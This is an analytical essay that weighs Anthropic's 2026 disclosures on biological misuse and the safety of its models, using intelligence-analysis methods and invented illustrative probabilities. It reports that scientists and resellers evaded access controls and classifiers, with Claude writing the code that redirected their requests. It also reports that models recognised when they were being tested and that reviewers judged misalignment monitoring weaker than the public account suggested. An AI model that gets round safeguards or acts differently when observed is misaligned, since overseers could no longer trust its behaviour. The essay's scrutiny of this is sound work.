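Anthropic also disclosed conduct suggesting that it took the danger less seriously. It pays people, through outside vendors, to converse with its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a risk report of 14 August in which Anthropic admitted that its biological classifiers had not run on any of these conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had produced about 133 million exchanges. Vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted these people, and many vendors could not have screened out even less capable attackers. Anthropic conceded that an attacker could probably have got hired.

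The company blamed a software setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the records that would have revealed the problem. Anthropic later had one of its models search everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public, but now considers it more likely that other gaps exist. Reading a random sample of the transcripts that the model did not flag would indicate how much it missed.

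Knowingly leaving the filters off to save money would have been strong evidence that managers did not believe their own warning. A mistake is weaker evidence, because believers make mistakes too. Still, people who fear a danger tend to look for gaps in their protections, and Anthropic conceded that its previous risk report, in February 2026, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Suppose a company that believed its warning would have a 10 percent chance of missing such a gap for eleven months, and one that did not would have a 30 percent chance. The likelihood ratio is then one third, so an outsider who had put the probability that Anthropic believed its warning at 71 percent should lower it to about 45 percent. These percentages are invented, and someone who thinks large companies often misconfigure software would lower the estimate less.

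Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, despite some damage to its reputation, and according to The Next Web no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. This is a reason to trust what Anthropic reports about its failures, but a much weaker reason to trust that a safeguard works everywhere the company thinks it does. In August 2025, while the filters were off for contractors, Stein-Perlman warned that some companies' protections seemed adequate when enabled but might not be running all the time. An outside auditor could check this by sending harmless test requests through every route into a model.

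### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Individuals can also send costly signals. Coxon announced in September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic because AI companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had worked there for four months, and employees receive their shares only after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

The value of the shares Coxon gave up is unknown, but the timing of his resignation matters more. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited two months, collected the shares and then posted the same warning, so leaving early makes it more likely that he was sincere. It doesn't rule out other motives, since he may have disliked the job, and his announcement drew more than 115 million views. He also kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he criticised that company too, writing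 that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Fortune, 2026).

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would under pressure to race. He had direct experience of models that recognised when researchers were testing them, which he called "just a daily fact" of the work. His resignation is good evidence that he was worried, and his account is some evidence about how models behave under test. His claim about how companies will behave under pressure is a forecast.

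Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is hardly evidence about biological weapons. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and that his concern was AI that improves itself without human help. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) places his warning among fears that AI will escape human control. However, he resigned in the same week that Anthropic published a report on biological research by its users, and the news site Common Dreams covered both in one article about catastrophic danger. A reader could easily have taken the resignation as support for the biological claims, but nothing Coxon reported about his work suggests that he had seen the evidence for them.

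Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, had been much closer to that evidence. He led the company's research on safeguards and was lead author on *Constitutional Classifiers*. Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* reports that his work had included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In his public letter, he mentioned biological weapons only in passing, as one of many connected crises. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* quotes him on the constant pressure inside the company "to set aside what matters most", but he did not say in that remark whether the pressure had affected any biological safeguard. He had joined in 2023, so he had passed the six-month point at which Coxon would have received shares.

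## Anthropic's 2026 report on five cases of biological research

Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) on 10 September, the same week that Jacob Coxon resigned. The report presents evidence from eight months of hacking, fraud, propaganda and other misuse of its models, including five cases of scientists using Claude for biological research. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. The company described what it had seen and why it was worried, but not who the scientists were or where they worked. Intelligence agencies often have to judge accounts like this, and outsiders can borrow some of their methods.

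### The five cases

All five cases involved *dual-use* research, which can lead to medicines or cause harm. The users were in places where Anthropic does not offer Claude and got around the company's restrictions to use it.

The first case came to light in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, in ways that would affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Scientists call work that gives an organism a new or stronger property *gain-of-function* research. The researchers seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to an unauthorised platform that served dozens of life scientists and passed some sensitive requests to a rival company's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but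 the platform's operator was back within days, and Claude later helped edit the chikungunya project's research outputs.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models block such work, so the researcher used two of the weakest models. Anthropic judged that these two gave mainly clerical help.

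The third case concerned orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox and mpox viruses. A customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 write a whole grant application in about an hour. The proposed study was about how such a virus weakens when it loses a particular gene.

The last two cases involved toxins. One researcher catalogued venom components and built software to optimise them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and antidepressants. Another redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep some of the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

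Anthropic withheld the institutions, the countries, and the specific agents and techniques, although it named the virus or type of virus in the first three cases. Its reason was that the people involved are working scientists who could be harmed if identified. "We do not assert that they intended harm," Anthropic wrote. This reason has little to do with hazardous knowledge or trade secrets, and while it is a good reason to withhold names, it is a poor one to withhold totals.

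Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but "some" had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic did not say how many. If "most" means at least 18 of 35, "some" could be from two to 17, or 6 to 49 percent. Weapons projects would be at most a part of those. Anthropic also did not say whether the five published cases were among the 35. It chose the five from across the eight months as the most notable and novel, so readers can infer little from them about how common such research is.

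### From the report to the headlines

Anthropic took the cases as evidence that states of concern had links to significant dual-use research, and that the people doing this research routinely evaded the company's access controls. It did not take them as evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". Bettelheim and Owens (2026) quoted this conclusion at length in their Axios piece, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*.

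Other journalists went further. Leong (2026) wrote for HotHardware under the headline *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes researchers using the models "to develop biological weapons". Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* opens in similar terms but later quotes the company's statement about intent. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* was more careful and said plainly that Anthropic was not alleging any intent to cause harm.

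Several outlets hedged with the word "possible", which solves only part of the problem. The word appears in the headlines of McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* and CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. In the New York Times, Volz wrote of "several potential plots" in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic had said that the research *could support* weapons development, which is true of a great deal of virology. But a "possible attempt" or a "potential plot" suggests that the scientists may have been trying to make a weapon. Volz later explained in the article that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate.

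Anthropic's wording encouraged the stronger reading. The report's introduction, which covers hackers and fraudsters as well as biologists, describes "threat actors" who tried to use Claude for "malicious activity". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later statement that it does not assert intent to harm. The heading of the bird flu case describes a research programme "engineering" a dangerous virus, but the text below it describes a plan in its very early phases.

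The headlines were also too reassuring, because "blocked" describes only a small part of what happened. The classifier stopped the original chikungunya requests and kept the bird flu researcher from using the stronger models. The other three projects continued with little or no interference until Anthropic banned the accounts. The company says this was by design in the two toxin cases, because the classifier is meant to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds.

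### Grading the source and the information

Analysts in many countries use the *Admiralty code* to grade a source separately from what it reports, because a reliable source can pass on a rumour and an unreliable one can be right. They grade the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if they cannot judge its reliability. They grade the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if they cannot judge its truth.

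A cautious outsider might grade three statements about the chikungunya case like this:

| Statement | Source | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asked Claude for help with the application | Anthropic, from its own records | B2: usually reliable, probably true |
| The work was to take place at a military institute | The unnamed applicants, as reported by Anthropic | F3: reliability unknown, possibly true |
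| The applicants were developing weapons | Andrew Weber, after reading the report | B6: usually reliable, truth unknown |

Anthropic gets a B in the first row because it can read its records and has a history of admitting its failures, such as the contractor conversations without filters. The information gets a 2 because no outsider has publicly confirmed it. Anthropic says it shared its findings with other AI companies and with government authorities. If the rival whose model received some of the requests publicly confirmed that it had found them in its own records, the 2 could become a 1.

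The second row has a weaker source because Anthropic learned about the institute from the application. An applicant might exaggerate a connection to a prestigious laboratory or name one that had not yet agreed to take part. Anthropic may have checked, but it did not describe how.

Weber was the US assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under President Obama. He reviewed the report before its release and told the Times that it contained examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also reviewed it and saw real-world support for fears about "bad actors". Both claimed more than Anthropic had. Volz does not report that either saw the conversations or learned the institutions' names. If they had only the report, they could interpret Anthropic's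 evidence but not confirm it. A later section discusses how one source can look like several.

Weber's experience is a reason to take his interpretation seriously, and he may know things about weapons programmes that he cannot discuss. But the figure in the table is 6 because outsiders cannot tell whether he was drawing on such knowledge or on the published pages.

### Comparing explanations for one case

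Richards Heuer of the CIA developed the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, a method for comparing explanations, and presented it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The agency's Center for the Study of Intelligence published the book, which is separate from the tournament study of almost the same name. The National Academies describe the method as perhaps the best known of analysts' structured techniques. Dhami (2019) explains that it is meant to counter confirmation bias by making analysts consider alternatives to the explanation they already favour.

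In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer tells analysts to begin by listing the possible hypotheses, preferably in a group with differing views. They then list the evidence and make a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Next, they judge how *diagnostic* each piece of evidence is, meaning how well it distinguishes between the hypotheses. A likelihood ratio measures this for two hypotheses. In *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer advises analysts to pay particular attention to evidence that makes a hypothesis less likely.

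The chikungunya project has at least three possible explanations. It may have served a weapons programme. A military or health body may have wanted it for defence or public health, for example to prepare a vaccine. Or ordinary academics may have been doing their own research and wanted a tool that was blocked in their country.

| Published fact | Weapons programme | Defence or public health | Ordinary academics | What the fact separates |
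|---|---|---|---|---|
| The work was planned for a military institute | Expected | Expected | Unusual | Military from academic work |
| The users hid their location | Expected | Expected | Expected | Nothing |
| The project would enhance a virus | Expected | Possible | Possible | Points weakly to weapons |
| The researchers applied for a grant | Possible | Expected | Expected | Points weakly away from weapons |
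| Later papers stressed functions the virus had lost | Possible | Possible | Possible | Almost nothing |

Anyone in a blocked country has to hide their location to use Claude, whether they are developing vaccines or weapons, so the scientists' hidden location is weak evidence of bad intent. The evidence would be stronger if they had hidden more than they needed to, for instance by keeping the project secret from their own colleagues.

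The grant application is one of the few facts that count against a weapons programme, which would be more likely to have a secret budget. It is only weak evidence, because a programme could use ordinary grants as cover. The project's aims are evidence for a weapons programme. If the aims double the odds of one and the grant application halves them, the odds stay the same.

The remaining evidence is the involvement of a military institute. Suppose an outsider starts with a 5 percent probability that the project serves a weapons programme, 35 percent that it is for defence or public health, and 60 percent that it is ordinary academic work. Suppose also that 70 percent of weapons projects would use a military institute, compared with 50 percent of defence and public health projects and 10 percent of academic ones. Multiplying each starting probability by the corresponding share gives 0.035,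 0.175 and 0.060, which add up to 0.27. Dividing each by that total gives updated probabilities of 13 percent for a weapons programme, 65 percent for defence or public health, and 22 percent for academic work.

All these inputs are invented, but many other choices would produce the same pattern. Learning about the institute more than doubles the probability of a weapons programme, but most of the probability taken from ordinary academics goes to defence and public health. The starting probabilities matter more than anything in the table. If the outsider knew that the country probably had an active weapons programme, and so started with 20, 30 and 50 percent, the same calculation would put the probability of a weapons programme at 41 percent.

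The vague progress reports come from the second toxin case, so they don't belong in this table. A reader who combines them with the military institute will imagine a project more suspicious than any that Anthropic described. Even in the second toxin case, the vagueness is only weak evidence of a weapons programme. Anthropic was also vague about the toxins, and nobody takes that as a sign that it is making weapons. A weapons programme would want vague descriptions, but so might a scientist who was protecting an unpublished discovery or a patent, or who thought the details hazardous.

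Anthropic raised a further difficulty by citing Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed that their work was basic or defensive. Scientists can therefore sincerely believe that their work is peaceful while it serves a hostile purpose. This means that a project that looks civilian may still be a weapons project, but looking civilian is not evidence that it is one. If 95 percent of weapons projects and 99 percent of civilian projects looked civilian from the outside, then looking civilian would slightly lower the odds that a project was for weapons.

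### The case for an innocent reading

Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons and defence at George Mason University, thinks that from the published facts "it is not possible to determine what, if any, relationship" there was to a weapons programme, according to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), a post on the physician Céline Gounder's newsletter. He pointed out that the pathogens already circulate in parts of the world and threaten public health there, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. The US military also pays for research on infectious diseases that could affect its troops.

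Koblentz acknowledged that the scientists might have got around access controls because they wanted secrecy, which can be a sign of a weapons programme. But he said they might only have wanted the most powerful tools for their research and careers. He thought it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret programme.

His remark about circulating pathogens applies best to chikungunya and bird flu. It does not cover the venom project, and it covers the orthopoxvirus project only if the work used a virus such as mpox rather than smallpox, which no longer exists in nature. His main objection is stronger, and he can make it without seeing the secret evidence, because anyone can check whether the published facts are enough to support a conclusion. Weber's claim that the scientists were weapons developers would need evidence that Anthropic did not publish.

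Another expert in AI and biosecurity, who asked Gounder not to name them, thought the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers wanting the same help that scientists in the United States and Europe can get. Readers cannot check this person's credentials or interests, but that matters little here because they can assess the argument themselves. However, the cases are also compatible with a weapons programme, and the expert did not say which explanation was more likely.

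Even sympathetic retellings can introduce errors. Gounder summarised the orthopoxvirus project as an attempt to help the viruses better evade immune defences. Anthropic described a plan to weaken a virus by removing a gene that disables those defences, though it added that such knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the gene's function.

### Likelihood and confidence

US intelligence agencies have rules for stating conclusions like these. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, set them out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgment. Confidence depends on factors such as the quality and quantity of the sources and how well the analyst understands the subject. Analysts may not state a confidence level and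 a likelihood in the same sentence. A paper from the National Intelligence University reports that assessments combining the two had confused senior readers.

Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen about 500 heads can be highly confident that the chance of heads is 50 percent. Someone handed an unfamiliar coin by a magician might also say 50 percent, but with little confidence, so ten heads in a row should change the second person's estimate much more than the first's.

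The directive also ties words to numbers. "Very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent, "unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent, and "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. An analyst who accepted the first calculation above could write:

> The chikungunya project is very unlikely to have served a weapons programme. We have low confidence in this judgment because it depends on one company's account and on assumptions about a country we cannot identify.

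Anthropic called the research "highly concerning" and wrote of "state actors of concern". These phrases have no agreed probability, so a reader can't tell what Anthropic's estimate was or how easily it might change. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence work, was clearer when he told the Times that Anthropic did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon.

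Anthropic did better on the directive's rule that analysts separate information from judgment, often marking its inferences with phrases such as "we infer" and "we estimate". It did less to meet the rule that analysts explain how a judgment fits with earlier ones. According to the September report, tests clearly showed that the company's 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, were well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. If Amodei had less skilled users in mind, that fits his remark about AI doubling or tripling the likelihood of success by mid-2025, but the company didn't explain this.

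Stating likelihood separately also helps readers distinguish it from the size of the possible harm. Anthropic told the Times that it had erred on the side of caution because missing malicious activity could have severe consequences. That is a sensible policy for closing accounts, even if a weapons programme is unlikely. The users had also broken the company's rules on where people may use Claude, so it could ban them without deciding what they intended. But a ban on these grounds is not evidence that Anthropic thought a weapons programme was likely, and Koblentz can reject the view that one was likely without objecting to the ban.

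### What the report establishes

If Anthropic read its records correctly, scientists in countries where it blocks Claude have used the model for advanced biology, some of them on state-supported projects. The company's bans did not keep a determined reseller out for long. Its classifiers stopped a narrow range of work and let through a much wider range that might also be dangerous. These findings do not depend on what the scientists intended.

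These findings are more believable because several embarrass Anthropic. The company admitted that an operator returned within days of a ban, that Claude wrote much of that platform's code for redirecting biology requests, and that its strongest widely available Opus model drafted an application for a customer the company had never approved. A company that only wanted to advertise its vigilance could have left these details out. But the remedies it recommends, such as identity checks and special access for trusted users, also fit its business, as a later section discusses.

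Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them. But he stressed that it had done so voluntarily, and that no US policy required companies to assess their models for such risks. He told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for grave national security risks. His praise is a reason to want more disclosures like this one, but it does not confirm any of the five cases, and Gounder does not suggest that Inglesby had inspected the evidence.

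The report is much weaker evidence about uplift. Anthropic estimated how much Claude had helped in only one case, the bird flu case, and thought the benefit there was limited. Writing a grant application in an hour saves time, but the 2025 laboratory trial found that written help does not necessarily lead to success in experiments. These users were also trained scientists, so their cases provide little evidence about whether AI helps novices.

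### The withheld facts that matter most

Knowing the country would probably change the judgment most. In the calculation above, changing only the starting point raised the probability of a weapons programme from 13 to 41 percent. Weber told the Times that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop biological weapons, but Anthropic blocks Claude in other countries too. Without naming the country or the scientists, Anthropic could say whether a government has publicly accused the country of running an offensive programme, and which government did so.

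Anthropic came close to doing so in the venom case. It wrote that international assessments of treaty compliance raise concerns about that location, that class of toxins and the use of AI for weapons. This may be the most informative fact in all five cases, because it bears on what the state might want as well as on what the research could do. But Anthropic did not identify the assessments, so readers cannot check how strong the concerns were or who raised them. The headlines were mostly about weapons in general, and the news stories gave the venom project less space than chikungunya.

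The next step would be to examine the institution. Koblentz said he would look at the researchers' publications and interests, the institute's affiliations, and the source of the money. A laboratory that had published openly on chikungunya for 20 years with health ministry funding would raise much less suspicion than one that had published nothing and answered to a weapons directorate. Anthropic could ask a few outside specialists to examine these records in confidence and estimate how likely each explanation is. They should give their estimates separately before discussing them, so that one confident member does not sway the rest.

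The specific techniques could also help show what the research was for, since some experiments are much more useful for a vaccine than for a weapon. Evidence of work on releasing an agent would help even more, and Anthropic lists such work among the clear signs of malicious intent. But these details are the most hazardous to publish, so only the specialists should see them.

The easiest figure to release is the number of worrying projects among the 35, because it would not identify a scientist or help anyone make a weapon. It would not settle any single case, but two out of 35 would suggest Anthropic had found a few exceptions, while 17 would suggest dual-use work was almost as common as ordinary science in the activity it searched.

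## A reassuring verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1

Nine days before it published the five cases, Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September. In it, Anthropic judged that the model falls short of the company's threshold for helping to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Outsiders cannot fully inspect the evidence for this reassuring judgment either. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Claude Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, and only vetted customers can use it directly.

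Anthropic has two thresholds in this area. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic finds it hard to tell whether a model has reached CB-1, so it treats Mythos 5.1 as if it had. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon. The reassurance covers only CB-2, and Anthropic says it holds that judgement "with some uncertainty".

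### How Anthropic reached the verdict

Anthropic asked specialists in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity to work out catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A score of 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, 3 means it is as good as consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means it offers rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2. Two of the three chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

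The company also ran a planning exercise with Frontier Design Group. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included plant disease specialists, and they scored only slightly higher than the other three. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This casts some doubt on the verdict, because it suggests that the model made up for most of the expertise the generalists lacked. But the plant disease specialists were not necessarily among the world's few leading experts. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have done the task without the model, but every team had it, so the exercise could not measure how much it helped.

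The automated tests were more worrying. On two long virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Those tasks concern known weapons, but the model also did well on the tests for CB-2. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had asked 57 people from the top of the American job market to predict how RNA sequences behave and to design better ones. Mythos 5.1 beat the 75th percentile of these people at design and the 90th at prediction. It also passed Anthropic's threshold on a test about the shells of harmless viruses used in gene therapy.

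Anthropic regards high scores on these tests as necessary but not sufficient for CB-2, so its verdict depends mainly on what people noticed while working with the model. They found that it rarely produced new ideas and tended to propose the same design however they asked. Its plans were optimistic and left out obstacles until someone challenged them. It also misreported some published findings, and some of its figures turned out to be guesses. An expert could catch these mistakes, but a team relying on the model because it had no expert might not.

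### Few experts and an earlier version

Three chemists is a small sample, especially when one of them gives a 0 and the other two disagree so strongly. The whole expert panel may have had fewer than ten members. Participants also generally used an earlier version of the model without safeguards, which occasionally refused requests or underperformed. Anthropic suspects that the disqualifying weaknesses were worse in this version than in the finished model. It says it saw similar weaknesses in the finished model, but that the difference modestly lowers its confidence.

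A calculation with invented probabilities shows which of these problems matters more. Suppose an outsider thinks it 30 percent likely that the model has crossed CB-2. If it has, each expert independently has a 30 percent chance of noticing and giving it a 4, and if it has not, no expert will give it a 4. The right-hand column adds a 20 percent chance that the tested version was too weak for any expert to notice.

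| Experts, none of whom gives a 4 | Belief that the model has crossed, if the tested version was good enough | The same, if it may have been too weak |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 17% |
| 8 | 2% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.03% | 8% |

More experts would help a lot if the tested version was good enough. If that is in doubt, going from eight experts to 20 would achieve little, because all of them could miss the same thing, and Anthropic would do better to have a few experts repeat the exercise with the finished model.

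The automated tests may also understate what the model can do. On the RNA problem, people had up to three hours, while the model had two hours of computing time and a limit of a million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). When Anthropic gave it 24 hours, twice as many tokens and eight graded reports from an older model, its results improved on every measure. The reports may explain part of the improvement, so a fair test would raise only the limits and check whether the scores keep rising.

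Biologists who had tried both models rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and sometimes lower. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, still assumes that the newer model has greater dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's summary reports modest gains. The ratings could mean that the new model is no better at this work, or that the experts tested a poor copy of it.

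### The threshold that moved

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a new definition of the novel-weapons threshold among the changes to the company's safety policy since its February report. According to The Next Web, the threshold used to cover a model that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers and now covers one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said in August that its models might give such attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold.

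Anthropic had been more definite about Mythos 5, writing in its system card that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. If "significantly uplift" means roughly the same as "significantly help", Mythos 5 would probably have crossed the old threshold, and so would Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic describes as at least as capable.

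Someone who reads "threshold not crossed" in February and again in September could therefore think that nothing has changed. Suppose a model's usefulness to weapons developers runs from 0 to 100, significant help begins at 50, and replacing a leading specialist begins at 80. Under the old rule, the threshold is 50, so an accurate "not crossed" means that the model gives no significant help. Under the new rule, the threshold is 80, so an outsider who initially thinks every value equally likely should still see a 37.5 percent chance that the model gives significant help, because 30 of the 80 remaining points lie above 50.

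The old wording, "significantly help", is vague, since a search engine arguably does that, while the new definition describes a situation testers can try to imitate. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), considers replacing scarce experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. For instance, a model could make a specialist several times faster without being able to replace her.

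Mowshowitz no longer takes such thresholds literally. He would expect a company to change the line if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed the line even if it technically had not. Anthropic's conduct fits the second expectation, since the company gave both Mythos models wider biological safeguards than their official rating required. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes handling this grey area by keeping the highest thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels below them, tied to how far a model removes particular obstacles. Companies would then have to announce a step they now take at their own discretion.

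Anthropic could also publish two verdicts whenever it changes a definition, one under the old wording and one under the new. Readers could then see whether the model fell below the threshold only because the definition had changed, and the verdicts would reveal no biological details.

### Reviewers who have seen more

The system card gives no outside organisation's opinion on the CB-2 verdict as a whole. Outsiders helped design the tests and served as red teamers and graders, but Anthropic combined the findings itself. It did report outside testing by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on how far the model could automate AI research. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in its governance, may request an external review of its risk reports, but had not done so by August.

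An outside reviewer's opinion is also testimony, and its weight depends on what she saw, what she is allowed to publish, and whether she could disagree without serious consequences for herself.

METR's work on other risks gives some idea of what access can add. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that there was little risk of catastrophe from its models acting against their developers' intentions. They read only the internal version of the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because the safeguards were good. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

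The private evidence on AI research was also less comforting than the public version. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was accurate, but a reader would have guessed a lower number.

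These two comparisons come from one company and cover subjects other than biology, but they are the best available hint about what the withheld material behind a reassurance contains. They agree with each other, and they suggest that an outsider who assumes the redacted biological evidence is as reassuring as the published evidence is probably being a little generous.

Companies can often veto the publication of reviews they commission. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, although it made no redactions and they kept all their conclusions. Suppose a reviewer would endorse a sound verdict 90 percent of the time and an unsound one 30 percent of the time. A published endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the veto does not change that, because a company would not block an endorsement. But if the company blocks every criticism, no review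 is published for 10 percent of sound verdicts and 70 percent of unsound ones, so the lack of a published review makes the odds that the verdict is unsound seven times higher. Outsiders can draw this conclusion only if they know that a review took place, which is a good reason for companies to announce reviews when they commission them.

The veto does weaken an endorsement if it makes the reviewer more timid. If she would endorse 60 percent of unsound verdicts to be sure of getting into print, the ratio drops from 3 to 1.5. A record of disagreeing is one sign that this has not happened. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February report, said that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August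 report, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but said that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for even its criticism of Anthropic to carry much weight. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Friendship would most likely make a reviewer too kind, so this objection gives more reason to discount METR's agreement with Anthropic than its criticism.

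Reviewers may also see far more evidence than they can publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers much more access, then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR, but they can see from the table how much they are taking on trust.

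For biology, SecureBio has published terms that deal with several of these problems. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters, and discloses in its report if its access was inadequate. It also discloses any funding and refuses payment that depends on the results. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information but may not use redactions to hide poor results, and SecureBio says whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. Outsiders can check each report against these promises. SecureBio would still be an imperfect judge of the Mythos 5.1 verdict, because it helped create several of the automated tests that Anthropic used, and a flaw in those tests could mislead both.

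### What Anthropic could safely publish

Outside review takes time, and some gaps in the public record don't need a reviewer. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies and drew up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. Its items include how many questions a test had, who graded the answers, how far the graders agreed, how people scored, and what results would have changed the company's conclusion. The checklist assesses the quality of the reporting, not of the tests themselves.

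McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company leave any hazardous detail out of the report, give it to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and print a statement from that body in the report. An example question might need to be withheld in this way, but the number of graders almost never would.

The first version of the checklist formally covers only benchmarks. When Epoch AI looked at Anthropic's biological tests in 2025, only about 40 percent were benchmarks in the narrow sense of automatically graded questions with fixed answers. The decisive evidence on Mythos 5.1 came from expert red teaming, so the checklist does not strictly apply to the evidence readers most need to assess, but its questions still work well for red teaming.

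| Question from the checklist | What Anthropic published | What it could safely add |
|---|---|---|
| Who graded? | "Independent domain experts" for the planning exercise | How many there were and how often they agreed |
| What is the human baseline? | 57 people for the RNA problem, none for the planning exercise | The score of a team without the model |
| Is there an example? | Descriptions of the tasks | A harmless or redacted question with the model's answer |
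| What would have changed the verdict? | Marks for notable scores on the automated tests | The expert ratings that would have meant CB-2 |
| Did anyone disagree? | The chemist who gave a 0 | Whether any staff or red teamers rejected the verdict |

The fourth row would help most. Anthropic lists the weaknesses that kept the model below the CB-2 threshold, but it does not say how many ratings of 4, or how good a generalist team, would have put the model above it. Without a rule set in advance, a company under pressure to release a model can always cite another weakness to keep it below the threshold. A published rule would also let outsiders predict the next verdict, which would give the company a track record.

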